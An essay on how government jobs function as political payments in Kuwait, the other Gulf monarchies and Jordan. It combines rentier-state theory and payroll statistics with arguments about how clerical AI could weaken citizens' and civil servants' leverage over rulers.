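# Government Jobs as Political Payment: What AI Changes in the Gulf States and Jordan

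## How a government job becomes a political payment

In Kuwait, a citizen who finishes university can register with the Civil Service Commission, which staffs the ministries, and expect the state to find them a job. Citizens of the other Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and of Jordan have similar expectations. These states employ a large share of their working citizens, and the secure jobs help rulers keep their citizens' political support, or at least their acquiescence. This unwritten exchange is the public-employment bargain. AI can now do much of the clerical work that governments nominally hired these citizens to do, and it is unclear what will happen to the bargain when the state no longer needs that work.

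A hypothetical student who graduated from Kuwait University in June 2026 with a business degree applies for a government job in general and learns later which one. Times Kuwait's *Civil Service Commission decouples job appointments from specific agencies* describes a summer round in which about 7,000 citizens were waiting to register and the Civil Service Commission stopped tying applicants to a particular agency, partly to avoid disruption to nominations. Her name may then appear in a batch of nominations, like the one on 9 October reported in Al-Anba's *ترشيح 5201 مواطن لـ 33 جهة حكومية* (2026) (in English, "Nomination of 5,201 citizens to 33 government bodies"). Another 882 names followed on 3 November. According to Al-Rakan (2026), in *ترشيح 882 مواطنا ومواطنة للعمل لدى الجهات الحكومية من المؤهلين لأول مرة*, that list included first-time candidates, people whom agencies had earlier rejected,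 and people who had themselves refused a post, so refusing one post evidently did not rule out a second nomination.

Her expectation is not a guarantee. The commission says it nominates people according to what agencies need, and Times Kuwait reported that it said the same of the 26,789 citizens it put forward between June and November 2024. Arab Times' *33,615 Kuwaitis waiting for jobs since six months* (2026) reports that 33,615 people had been on the manpower authority's register of job seekers for over half a year, 18,629 of them university graduates. The register includes people looking for private work, so it overstates the queue for the ministries. Citizens who hold government posts are the insiders of the bargain, and those who want one and cannot get it are the outsiders.

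Not every graduate wants a government job, either. Arab Times' *Kuwaitis Favor Private Sector Over Government Employment* (2025) reports that 37% of the job seekers who registered between January and mid-November 2025 had applied to private firms, about 6,200 people, while roughly 10,500 chose the government. Older figures look much more lopsided. According to Times Kuwait's *Most Kuwaitis refuse to work in private sector*, 59% of young Kuwaitis turned down the private jobs that the authorities offered them in 2017, and 80% did in 2018. The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because refusing a particular offer is different from choosing where to apply, but the government comes out ahead in both.

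The economist Hazem Beblawi wrote in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) that every citizen of an oil state had "a legitimate aspiration to be a government employee" and that the state usually fulfilled it. He added that civil servants tended to see their main duty as being available in the office during working hours, *al-dawam* in Arabic. A more recent example from Kuwait is poor evidence about a normal year because it comes from a regional emergency in 2026, when the government ordered ministries to keep 30% of staff in the office and the rest on rotation. People Matters, a trade publication, quoted an official who put the actual working day at about 5.5 hours for men and 5 for women. The low attendance did not stop the hiring. When the government called everyone back, it also nominated 4,567 more citizens to 34 government bodies, People Matters reported.

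A patronage job is a post that the state gives more for its political effect than for the work. Few jobs are purely patronage. Teachers on the same payroll teach, and even a slack office eventually issues permits. The salary is a single payment for both the political purpose and the work, and nobody records how much is for each.

### Rent, and the states that live on it

Most of the money for government salaries is rent. In classical economics, rent is the reward for owning something scarce, such as land or a mine, as distinct from wages and profit. Beblawi quotes Alfred Marshall's phrase, "the income derived from the gift of nature". A barrel of Gulf oil sells for far more than it costs to extract, and most of the difference goes to the state, which owns the field. For a state, rent is income from a resource, foreign aid or a useful location, rather than from taxing what its people produce.

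Economists first used the term "rentier state" for European states that lent money abroad. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in 1970. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes his definition of a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Beblawi tightened the definition with four conditions. First, rent must predominate, since every economy contains some, though Beblawi concedes that this is a matter of judgment. Second, the rent must come from abroad, because rent paid inside a country is only a transfer, and somebody at home must be producing enough to pay it. Third, only a few people generate the rent, while the majority distribute or spend it. This rules out a country living on tourism if most of its people work to earn that income. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient. The Gulf of the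 1980s fitted this definition closely, as oil supplied more than 90% of budget revenue and employed 2 to 3% of the labour force.

Beblawi's essay also appeared in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 Istituto Affari Internazionali volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Luciani drew a related distinction between production states, which live by taxing the domestic economy, and allocation states, which receive money from abroad and decide who gets it. He inferred that an allocation state need not answer to its citizens because it does not rely on their taxes.

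Beblawi thought the arrangement also changed how people regard income. In his account, reward in a rentier economy depends on a person's situation, above all citizenship, rather than on work or risk. Migrants, who fill most private jobs in the Gulf, are the exception because they are paid for their work; Beblawi called them "part of the labor force but not of the society". Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* uses the term "citizenship rents" for the entitlements, jobs, subsidised goods and business opportunities that the state provides to citizens. It uses public wages and subsidies as a rough proxy for these rents, and in 2020/21 they took up 71% of Kuwait's budget.

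Jordan has no such oil wealth and belongs to the group of states that Beblawi called semi-rentier. These states live partly on aid from great powers and Arab oil exporters, fees for pipelines and transit, and money sent home by citizens working abroad. They also tax their people. Remittances fit the definition badly because workers earn them and households receive them, and Ross points out that Beblawi's own wording excludes them. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, would still count them, along with aid and the rents that governments create by manipulating the economy, arguing that the literature has overemphasized oil. In semi-rentier states, public employees get less from the bargain. Beblawi described them as very low-paid individually and very expensive as a group. Their salaries also depend partly on foreign donors, who can change their minds.

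### Ross's rentier effect

Ross, a political scientist, collected explanations from case studies of the Middle East for why money from abroad would keep citizens quiet. He grouped them into three mechanisms, which he collectively called the "rentier effect".

The taxation effect is the most familiar. A government with enough oil revenue taxes its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay no tax are less likely to demand representation. The argument draws on early modern England and France, where monarchs' attempts to raise money led to demands for representation. Ross cites Laurie Brand's study of Jordan as an example of the same process in reverse, because pressure for political representation rose when aid and remittances fell in the 1980s. But Ross also cites John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever worked this way. Harsh taxes there had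 led to revolts, mostly in the countryside, but not to demands for democracy.

Under the spending effect, governments use oil money to pay for patronage, which dampens demands that might otherwise surface. All authoritarian governments try this, but oil exporters have unusually large budgets for it. Under the group-formation effect, a rich government can keep independent bodies from forming, such as a business class with its own money or the clubs and associations that sit between family and state. Scholars disagree about how deliberate this is. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s set out to destroy independent civic institutions, while Ruth First, writing on Libya, found no consistent policy against a local business class.

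Public employment works mainly through the spending effect. MEIRSS's *GCC Economic Diversification* (2019), an essay from a Middle East think tank, argues that nationals on high government salaries are unlikely to challenge the status quo. A job also has advantages over other favours as a form of payment. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, shared out oil money by having the state buy land at prices hardly related to its market value. Beblawi traces this method to the wish to bind notable families to the new state. A land purchase pays only landowners, and only once, whereas a ministry post can go to any graduate and pays every month for as long as the employee keeps it.

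It is less clear that government jobs prevent groups from forming. They may do so in the sense that a graduate on the state payroll is not building an independent business. But *Laboring Against Themselves* (Suliman Al-Atiqi, 2013) recounts how thousands of Kuwaiti public employees went on strike in 2011 for better pay and benefits, and how the government had granted a 25% rise by March 2012. Because most citizens were on one payroll, they had a single employer to organise against. The strikers wanted a larger share of the rent, though, rather than the right to choose the government.

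Two further mechanisms in Ross's article sit outside the rentier effect. Oil money can pay for police and soldiers who suppress dissent (the "repression effect"), and growth based on oil may fail to bring the education and specialised occupations that elsewhere go with democracy (the "modernization effect"). Whether oil hinders democracy at all is a matter of long statistical dispute, and Kuwait has been an awkward case for the theory. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that the emirate ought to have been sinking deeper into autocracy as its dependence on oil rose, and that its politics showed otherwise. (The emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024.)

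### What a ruler needs from citizens

A ruler may depend on citizens for taxes, for the work that keeps offices, schools and clinics running, for armed service, and for acquiescence, meaning that they do not strike, riot or back a rival. Arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between these kinds of dependence. The table shows how oil income and clerical AI affect each one.

| What the ruler needs | After oil | Effect of clerical AI | What a government job gets the ruler |
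|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mostly gone in the Gulf, partly in Jordan | None directly | Nothing; the job costs revenue |
| Work | Smaller, since migrants do most private-sector work, but citizens still staff the offices | Shrinks this need first | Some work, sometimes very little |
| Armed service | Remains; oil pays for the forces, and citizens serve in them | Little | Soldiers and police |
| Acquiescence | Remains, with more money available to buy it | None directly | The main return on the salary |

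The revenue row is rentier theory in brief, and it means that one large form of dependence had gone from the Gulf decades before anyone automated an office. Software that drafts letters, checks applications and answers enquiries affects the next row down. (AI for surveillance or for weapons could bear on the lower two, but it is a different technology with a different purpose.)

Armed service has, if anything, grown. Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait all introduced compulsory military service for men between 2013 and 2017. Regional danger is one explanation. MEIRSS offers another, noting that all three programmes include civic education and that Qatar's defence minister said service would help to make "ideal citizens". On that reading, conscription is partly a way to secure acquiescence that costs less than a salary.

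Gulf rulers' responses to the Arab uprisings of 2011 show most clearly that they expected government jobs to buy political calm. Al-Atiqi reports that Saudi Arabia issued decrees worth an estimated $130 billion, including a 15% pay rise for government employees and more than 60,000 new law-enforcement jobs, and that Oman, facing protests, announced 50,000 new government posts. The Omani civil service probably did not need 50,000 more workers that year. The Saudi law-enforcement jobs gave the government more police as well as providing young men with salaries.

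It is unclear how much these payments achieved. Qatar had seen no unrest before it raised public-sector pay for nationals by 60%, so its calm cannot be credited to the raise. Bahrain also announced benefits, but its political crisis continued. Officials sometimes gave other reasons for the payments. Kuwait, for example, presented its grant of 1,000 dinars to every citizen as a gift for the fiftieth anniversary of independence. The episode is good evidence of what rulers believed citizens would accept in return for staying quiet, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

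A ruler can also reduce the number of people to be paid. Noria Research describes efforts in Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman to reduce the number of citizens, and interprets them as a way to make the remaining rents last longer. Kuwait has gone furthest. Under a decree of December 2024, it reviewed the citizenship of more than 32,000 women who had gained it by marriage, and 2,500 lost it in January 2025 alone. On the day Al-Anba published the 5,201 nominations, it also reported a decision that ten people had lost Kuwaiti nationality. The state therefore has some control over whose acquiescence it needs.

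Roughly speaking, the state does not need the Kuwaiti graduate's taxes. It has some use for her work, though software is reducing it, and it would still prefer that she and her family not protest. If AI removes most of the remaining need for citizens' office work, does a ruler also have less need for their acquiescence, and does the ruler keep providing jobs to secure it?

There are four main views of what AI will change. The first is that it frees the ruler, because a state that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work will eventually stop paying for them. The second is that little changes, because the job was always a payment, and a salary keeps an idle clerk as quiet as a busy one. The third is that AI endangers the ruler, because automation gives the government a reason to hire less, and every graduate it does not hire becomes an outsider with a grievance. The fourth is that governments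 will keep the payment but change its form, either to a regular income for every citizen or to work that machines do not yet do.

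## How many citizens the Gulf states and Jordan employ, and at what cost

The stakes in these four views depend on how many citizens the state employs and what it pays them. Kuwait has the best recent figures. The Public Authority for Civil Information's registry listed 397,165 Kuwaitis in government jobs on 30 June 2026. That was 80.1% of the 495,697 Kuwaitis in the workforce, according to *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026), the payroll trade body GPA's summary of a Kuwait Times report. The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the country's economy, *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), also puts the share at about 80%.

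Kuwait's government employs a fairly ordinary share of the country's workforce. At the end of 2025 it had 525,500 employees of all nationalities, or 16.3% of a workforce of 3.2 million, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Private Sector Employs 96% Expatriates* (2026). Derasat's *Public Vs. Private Sector Employment*, a commentary from a Bahraini think tank, gives about 20% as typical worldwide. The World Bank's *Tackling the public sector wage bill in the GCC* says that many members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six monarchies, have no larger a proportion of public servants than the Scandinavian countries. Kuwait is unusual because almost all its private workers are migrants, so its citizens are concentrated in the one part of the economy that the ruler controls directly. Based on the registry figures in Arab Times, roughly two in five Kuwaitis over the age of 15 work for the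 government, and most families probably have at least one government salary.

### Why the Kuwaiti counts disagree

Other counts put the government's share of the Kuwaiti workforce above 80%, usually because they leave some people out of the total. At the end of 2025 the registry had 493,400 Kuwaitis in the workforce, with 395,110 in government and 67,200 in private firms. The other 31,000 or so may have been self-employed or looking for work. Leaving them out raises the government's share to 85%.

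The Central Statistical Bureau keeps a separate count that excludes the military. Al-Hattab (2026), in *441.2 ألف موظف كويتي... ثلاثة أرباعهم في القطاع الحكومي* ("441,200 Kuwaiti employees, three quarters of them in the government sector"), reports that 367,500 of the 441,200 Kuwaiti employees worked for the government at the end of 2025. That is 83%, although the article gives 76%, which matches the share of the 482,200 government posts held by Kuwaitis.

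The bureau's series is still the best guide to long-run trends. GLMM's *Kuwait*, a set of tables from a research programme on Gulf labour markets, explains that the bureau combines four sets of records. The Civil Service Commission's records cover most of the public sector, the civil registry adds public bodies that the commission's records leave out, and two other authorities cover private firms and domestic workers. By this count, the government employed 263,865 Kuwaitis at the end of 2014 and 383,993 in early 2024, a rise of 46%. The number fell to 377,232 in early 2025 and, if Al-Hattab's figure belongs to the same series, to 367,500 by the end of that year.

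Part of that last fall may reflect Kuwait's withdrawal of citizenship from thousands of people at the time. Anyone who lost citizenship but kept a government post would have been counted as non-Kuwaiti afterwards. During 2025, the number of Kuwaitis in government fell by nearly 10,000, while the number of non-Kuwaitis rose by about 15,000. For 2024, the IMF points instead to subdued hiring and a high number of retirements. It adds that Kuwaitis filled more new jobs in private firms than in government that year, for the first time in a decade.

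Kuwait's two official counts of working citizens moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2026. The statistical bureau's total, which had already fallen during 2025, fell again to 431,385 by June 2026, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *3 044 ملايين شخص في سوق العمل الكويتي بنهاية يونيو 2026* ("3.044 million people in Kuwait's labour market at the end of June 2026"). The registry's total rose slightly. Arab Times reported that the number of working Kuwaitis rose from 449,588 to 493,400 during 2025, but the first figure matches the bureau's total for the end of 2024 and the second comes from the registry, so most of the apparent rise of 44,000 is probably due to the switch of source. Showing whether Kuwait is cutting or adding posts requires two figures from the same source.

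### What Kuwait pays

The public wage premium is how much more the government pays than private employers do for a comparable worker. The IMF puts it at 40 to 60% in Kuwait, where government jobs also offer better security and shorter hours. For comparison, Derasat's *Shrinking the Public Sector in the GCC* gives a difference of 10 to 20% between average public and private salaries in the European Union.

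The IMF's range is a better measure of the premium than plain averages, which show a much smaller gap. Times Kuwait has reported average government pay for Kuwaitis of 1,602 dinars a month. Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026) puts the average for Kuwaitis in the private sector at 1,433 dinars in June 2026, which would make government pay only about 12% higher. But the few Kuwaitis who work in private firms may be unusually qualified or senior, in which case their average overstates what a typical ministry clerk could earn there. The 29% rise in that average also suggests that the mix of workers changed. According to an annex to the IMF's report, the premium has been eroding.

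The averages are more useful for comparing men and women on the government payroll. In the Times Kuwait figures, Kuwaiti women earned about 1,390 dinars a month in government and 1,070 in private firms, a difference of 30%, compared with about 15% for men. On these raw figures, women stood to lose more pay than men by moving to private work. Women held 60% of the government posts held by Kuwaitis in early 2025, according to GLMM's tables.

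Foreigners working for Kuwait's government earned an average of 641 dinars, and Kuwaitis earned two and a half times as much. Some of that difference must reflect rank and occupation, so not all of it is a political payment. Still, a government that wanted only the work would have a strong reason to hire more foreigners, and Kuwait's government mostly hires citizens.

The total wage bill depends on which of two definitions is used. In its discussion of public pay, the IMF puts the bill, including allowances, at over 31% of GDP in the 2024/25 fiscal year. Its budget table for the same year shows compensation of employees at 9.7 billion dinars, or 19.8% of GDP. Adding the table's line for grants, worth 11.4% of GDP, gives 31.2%. The IMF does not spell out this sum, but much of the grant money probably goes to public bodies that pay their own staff, which would explain the higher figure. Compensation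 alone took 42% of government spending that year, and compensation plus grants took 66%.

Press reports use both definitions, generally without saying which. Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* gives 9.6 billion dinars for salaries and wages in the final accounts for 2024/25, which agrees with the IMF's narrow figure. For 2026/27, Times Kuwait reports 15.8 billion for wages in a budget of 26.1 billion. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, cites the Kuwaiti finance ministry for the same amount but calls it "salaries and similar expenses", and it equals the sum of the IMF's projections for compensation (10.1 billion) and grants (5.7 billion). Comparing the Al Majalla and Times Kuwait figures would therefore suggest that pay rises by almost two-thirds in two years, when the increase on the IMF's narrow series is about 4%.

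Kuwait's pay structure makes its wage bill hard to control. The IMF describes about 20 pay scales and 60 types of allowance. Basic pay has not changed for decades, so ministries have raised salaries through allowances, which now make up as much as 70% of some salaries. The finance ministry barely supervises these allowances, and promotion depends more on length of service than on performance. In January 2026, the Civil Service Council approved amendments that would tie allowances to performance. The IMF wants Kuwait to go further by hiring only enough people to replace those who retire and by keeping pay rises below inflation. In the IMF's reform scenario, a smaller wage bill would save 2.5% of GDP a year by 2030. If hiring continued at its current pace, the bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050.

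None of this will force Kuwait's government to cut staff soon. The 2026/27 budget assumes oil at $57 a barrel and would need $90.50 to balance, and Okaz reports an expected deficit of about $32 billion. But the IMF estimates that Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $1 trillion, more than six times the country's annual output. Kuwaiti law restricts withdrawals from a large part of the fund, so the government cannot freely use all of it to pay salaries. Even so, the IMF rates the risk of a debt crisis as low. If the government uses AI to reduce its staff in the next few years, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the only reason.

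### The other Gulf states

According to the IMF, Kuwait spends a far larger share of its GDP on government employees than any of the other five Gulf monarchies, so its figures don't represent the Gulf as a whole.

In Oman, by contrast, about half of working citizens have private jobs. GulfBase (2025), reporting national statistics for 2024, counts 392,011 insured Omanis in government and 348,866 in private firms, which puts 53% in government. Oman Observer's *220,000 new Omani jobs required by 2030 to meet growth targets* cites the IMF for a private share of 56%, which would leave at most 44% for the state. The two counts presumably cover different groups of workers. Private jobs often pay poorly. Nearly 40% of Omanis in private firms earned between 325 and 400 rials a month, against 1.3% of those in government. An Omani who doesn't get a government job therefore has a better chance than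 a Kuwaiti of finding other work, but that work may well be near the bottom of the pay scale. *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman* (Tabti and Troug, 2025) argues that the pay gap and limited movement between the sectors have discouraged Omanis from improving their skills.

Oman's budget headings do not show how much it spends on wages. KPMG's *Analysis of Oman's State Budget 2026* (2026) puts civil ministries at 39% of spending and defence and security at 26%, but both headings can include much besides salaries.

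The comparable figures for Bahrain and Qatar are old. Derasat reports that Bahrainis in the public sector earned about 55% more than those in the private sector between 2000 and 2010, without adjusting for the kind of job. It also reports that 88% of employed Qataris worked in the public sector in 2009, compared with 86% of employed Kuwaitis. Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *توظيف 433 بحرينيا بالقطاع الحكومي في النصف الأول من 2026* (2026) ("433 Bahrainis hired in the government sector in the first half of 2026") suggests that Bahrain's government now hires sparingly. Kuwait's Civil Service Commission nominated twelve times as many people in a single batch that October, though the nominees had not yet been hired and Kuwait has more citizens.

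Derasat says that most Emiratis, like Gulf citizens in general, end up in public jobs, but gives no percentage. The most serious omission from the comparison is Saudi Arabia, which has by far the most citizens of the six. The IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025), a report on all six economies, still lists the gap between public and private pay among the problems that Gulf governments need to address. According to the World Bank, the gap is widest for entry-level and low-skilled jobs. Governments can place large numbers of people most easily in these jobs, some of which consist of the routine office work that AI now does.

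### Jordan's smaller and cheaper version

Jordan employs a much smaller share of its citizens than Kuwait does. *The Evolution of the Structure of Employment and Job Quality in Jordan* (Assaad and Khraise, 2026) uses a panel survey of Jordanian households conducted in 2010, 2016 and 2025. In 2025, 41% of employed Jordanians and 47% of employed Jordanian women worked in the public sector, including state-owned companies, compared with fewer than 1% of foreign workers.

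However, only about 26% of Jordanians aged 15 and over have a job of any kind, so roughly one adult citizen in nine has a public job. Public employment of Jordanians is also growing slowly. It rose by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2016 and by 1.4% a year from 2016 to 2025, while formal private employment grew by 5.3% a year in the later period.

*Jordan's employment and unemployment* (Al-Masaeid, 2026) uses the same survey to put monthly pay at 521 dinars in government and 423 in the private sector, a difference of 23%. These figures are averages according to the report's summary but medians according to its main text. The difference is not strictly a pay premium, because the figures do not compare similar workers. They also appear to cover all nationalities, and the many Syrians and Egyptians in informal private jobs probably pull the private figure down. The gap is wider for women, at 519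 dinars against 395. Al-Masaeid argues that higher pay, stability and full social security coverage encourage people to queue for public posts even though most new jobs are private.

Jordan's costs are large for a country without oil. Petra's *Payroll, Pension Obligations, Annual Raises Account for 60% of 2026 Current Expenditures* (2025), from the state news agency, puts salaries and pensions at 6.835 billion dinars of the 11.456 billion in current spending in the draft 2026 budget. Pensions account for 1.82 billion of that. (Petra prints "million", but the total adds up only in billions.) Jordan News' *Payroll Spending Rises by 274 Million Dinars Compared to the Current Year* puts the payroll at 5.014 billion, up from 4.108 billion in 2022, which is almost exactly Petra's total minus pensions. Salaries alone take about 44% of current spending.

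Both reports combine civil servants with soldiers, police and intelligence officers, so they do not show how much of the payroll goes to office workers. The survey does not separate these groups either, because its largest category of employment for Jordanians is "public administration and defense". The distinction matters because clerical AI could affect the office payroll but would hardly affect the military one.

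The table gives the figures for all seven states. A dash means a comparable figure is missing. The figures' dates differ too much to rank the states.

| Country | Employed nationals who work for the state | Public pay above private pay | Pay as a share of government spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 80.1%, June 2026 (GPA, from the civil registry) | 40–60% for comparable jobs, 2026 report (IMF) | 42%, or 66% with grants, 2024/25 (calculated from IMF) |
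| Saudi Arabia | — | — | — |
| UAE | A majority, undated (Derasat) | — | — |
| Qatar | 88%, 2009 (Derasat) | — | — |
| Oman | 53% of insured Omanis, 2024 (GulfBase) | — | — |
| Bahrain | — | About 55%, unadjusted, 2000–2010 (Derasat) | — |
| Jordan | 41%, 2025 (Assaad and Khraise) | 23%, unadjusted, 2025 (Al-Masaeid) | 44% of current spending, or 60% with pensions, 2026 draft budget (Jordan News; Petra) |

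### Who gets the jobs in Jordan

The main divide in Kuwait is between citizens and non-citizens. Jordan also has a divide among its citizens, between East Bankers, whose families lived east of the River Jordan before 1948, and Jordanians of Palestinian origin.

The monarchy's tie to East Bank families and tribes is older than the independent state. Abdullah, a Hashemite prince from the Hejaz in western Arabia, became emir of Transjordan in 1921 with little local following and hardly any revenue. Britain provided a subsidy and the officers for his army, the Arab Legion. From the early 1930s the Legion recruited among Bedouin tribes whose income from herding and raiding was collapsing. A soldier's pay gave them a stake in a state they once had good reason to resist. Administrative posts gave settled families a similar stake.

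The wars of 1948 and 1967 brought hundreds of thousands of Palestinians into Jordan, and most of them became citizens. In 1970 and 1971 the army fought Palestinian armed groups for control of the country. Afterwards the government relied even more on East Bankers to staff the army, the security services and the ministries, while many Jordanians of Palestinian origin worked in private business or in the Gulf. But Palestinian Jordanians have also served as ministers and taught in state schools, and many East Bankers have no government job.

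The king thus gets armed service and acquiescence, two of the things a ruler may need from citizens, largely from the same families. For them a public salary is also a sign of their standing with the monarchy, which makes it harder to replace with a private job at the same pay. The strength of the preference for East Bankers today is hard to judge, because the survey counts every citizen as Jordanian, and Assaad and Khraise divide them by sex, wealth and education but not by origin.

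Jordanians at every level of wealth rely heavily on public employment. The share working for the government has been falling among the poorest men and among more educated workers, but rising among the less educated. Men are concentrated in public administration and defence. Just over half of employed Jordanian women work in education, health and social work, so a woman on the public payroll is more likely to be a teacher or a nurse than a clerk.

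### How Jordan pays

Jordan pays these salaries mainly out of taxes, especially sales tax, and covers the rest with foreign grants and borrowing. Remittances help indirectly, because households pay tax when they spend them. Aid has helped fund these jobs since the British subsidy, and the United States and the Gulf monarchies have been among the main donors in recent decades.

A Kuwaiti without a government post loses a share of the oil money, but because Jordan relies on taxes, a Jordanian without one also pays sales tax that helps to fund other people's government salaries. Many people are in that position, since unemployment among Jordanians was 21% in 2025. Petra's report presents the payroll as a support for the economy because salaries and pensions put nearly 570 million dinars a month into circulation. Some of this comes back as tax, but the government has to raise or borrow the money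 first.

### Jobs that the figures miss

Countries differ in whether they classify state-owned companies as public or private employers. Jordan's survey counts them as public. In Kuwait, the state owns the national oil company and its subsidiaries, and citizens make up 93.58% of the oil sector's workforce, according to Arab Times' *Kuwaitization in oil sector witnesses significant leap* (2026). It is unclear whether the registry counts all of these citizens as government employees. If it counts some as private employees, the state pays more than 80% of working Kuwaitis, but no more than about 94%, even if every "private" job held by a Kuwaiti is in a state company.

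Employment in the security services is even harder to measure. Kuwait's statistical bureau leaves out the military, and the registry puts 385,100 Kuwaitis into a single category for public administration, defence and social security. It lists only 1,357 Kuwaitis in education and 1,311 in health. Kuwait has far more teachers than that, so the registry must classify most public employees by employer rather than by occupation. Its industry figures therefore don't distinguish between soldiers, teachers and clerks, and estimating what AI could do for the Kuwaiti state requires occupational data.

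No payroll records how many posts involve little work, though that figure would help most in judging the four views. The IMF observes that Kuwait's government scores below its Gulf peers for effectiveness despite paying more. Idle staff could explain this, but so could busy staff following bad procedures, and the score is based partly on perceptions. In Jordan, however, 22% of public-sector workers in the 2025 survey reported working 49 hours a week or more, up from 18% in 2016. Hours are a poor measure of output, and people may exaggerate them, but these reports are a reason not to assume that most people on a large public payroll have nothing to do.

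## View one: a state that no longer needs its people's work will stop paying for them

The most pessimistic of the four views comes largely from two works on advanced AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that governments and companies will stop investing in ordinary people once AI does the work that made people worth investing in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about economies, cultures and states. Both assume that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all paid work, from ministry paperwork to much of what soldiers and police do. Neither is mainly about the Gulf, but both use rentier states as a precedent.

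### How AI income could weaken the reason to invest in people

Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. These investments also make citizens harder to ignore, because educated and productive people can bargain.

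AI that replaces workers would remove the state's financial reason to spend on its people. Profits would go to whoever owns the models, chips, data centres and power plants, and the government would tax those owners instead of wages. A school would then cost money without adding to future revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that parents may well still want human teachers, but the state will have no incentive to fund the school. Competition between states makes this worse, because a government that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money.

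Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but they put more weight on the fact that institutions cannot run without people, a dependence nobody designed. In their account, states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed them towards mass education and wider political rights. Their example of what happens when that need weakens is the rentier state, whose ruler can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. They do not think redistribution would restore the balance, because if the government hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens depend on the government and have little to withhold from it.

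Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse from oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and a state living on oil still needs people to manage the money. AI keeps improving, and it could do the government's work as well as generate the revenue that funds it.

Gulf rulers already do without most taxes, so the change for them is that they would no longer need their citizens' work. Jordan's government still relies on taxes, and it may not get much AI income to replace them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that multinational AI companies can record their profits in low-tax countries. They propose a surcharge on AI use that governments would collect in the country where people use it. Without a similar measure, automation could leave Jordan's government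 with fewer taxpayers and no new rent, making it more dependent on its remaining taxpayers and donors.

### What civil servants can withhold

Civil servants have leverage that rentier theory, which focuses on revenue, mostly leaves out. They can stop work, delay an order or keep information from their superiors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply the law and that soldiers can refuse to shoot. AI systems, if the government can control them, would not build their own power base or object on principle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings but would need it much less if obedient AI performed the key functions.

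In October 2011, a strike by about 3,000 Kuwaiti customs employees showed that a small group of state workers can disrupt oil exports. Oil workers had just won pay rises of up to 66%, according to the *2012 Annual Survey of Violations of Trade Union Rights* (2012), and staff in several ministries walked out in the hope of similar terms, although Kuwait officially allowed strikes only in private firms. Every tanker carrying crude needs customs clearance to leave the country, according to TradeArabia's *Customs staff begin strike in Kuwait* (2011), so the customs staff held up at least five tankers even though they neither pumped nor shipped oil. The government threatened to bring in outside replacements, Fox News (2011) reported. The staff went back after two days with a promise that officials would meet their demands, according to TradeArabia's *Kuwait customs workers end strike* (2011),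 though oil shipments had resumed before the strike ended.

Much of the work of clearing cargo is checking documents, and Gulf customs authorities already use AI for some of it. QNA's *Marking International Customs Day.. GCA Launches New Package of AI Services* describes a Qatari tool that reads shipping documents and classifies the goods. Abu Dhabi Customs uses AI to compare declared values with reference prices and flag doubtful documents. Kuwait has introduced automated pre-clearance for goods arriving by land, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait introduces automated pre-clearance mechanism to speed up cargo release* (2026). Someone still has to open suspicious containers, but a government with a similar system at its ports could probably clear a tanker during a strike, and customs staff would lose most of the leverage they had in 2011.

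Kuwait's oil strike of April 2016, over a plan to reform public pay, suggests how strikers fare when their employer has substitutes. Argus Media's *Kuwait oil sector strike to begin on 17 April* (2016) had predicted that foreign employees, who would lose their jobs if they joined, would keep the industry running. Output still fell from 3 million barrels a day to as little as 1.1 million. But exports continued from 12 million barrels in storage, and the strike cost the country only $175–200 million, according to Anderson (2016), in *Kuwait lost up to $200m during oil strike*. Business Recorder reported that the government refused to negotiate and the union gave up after three days. The stored oil could have covered a shortfall of that size for about six days, so a longer strike might have gone differently. Office AI could not have done the oil workers' jobs, but in a ministry it could serve,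 like the foreign employees, as a substitute that will not join the strike.

Jordan's teachers are a harder case for view one. In September 2019 their 100,000-member union began a four-week strike that affected about 4,000 public schools. The government first offered rises of 24 to 31 dinars a month, Business Recorder (2019) reported, which was less than a tenth of even the lowest teachers' salaries. It eventually agreed to rises of 35 to 75% depending on rank, apologised to the teachers and dropped the penalties against strikers, according to The Jordan Times' *Gov't, JTA ink agreement that ends teachers' month-long strike*. AI can now explain fractions and mark homework, but a school also looks after hundreds of children while their parents work. The teachers also had public sympathy, which an AI tutor would not have changed. VOA reported that many parents kept their children at home in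 solidarity.

The government regained its advantage over the union the next year without using AI. It froze public-sector pay rises in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and in July the union published a plan to recover the money, with another strike as the last step. Twelve days later, police raided the union's offices and arrested all 13 board members, Human Rights Watch (2020) reported, and the attorney general closed the union for two years. The government still needed teachers and kept employing them, but it had found a way to stop them from acting together to press their demands.

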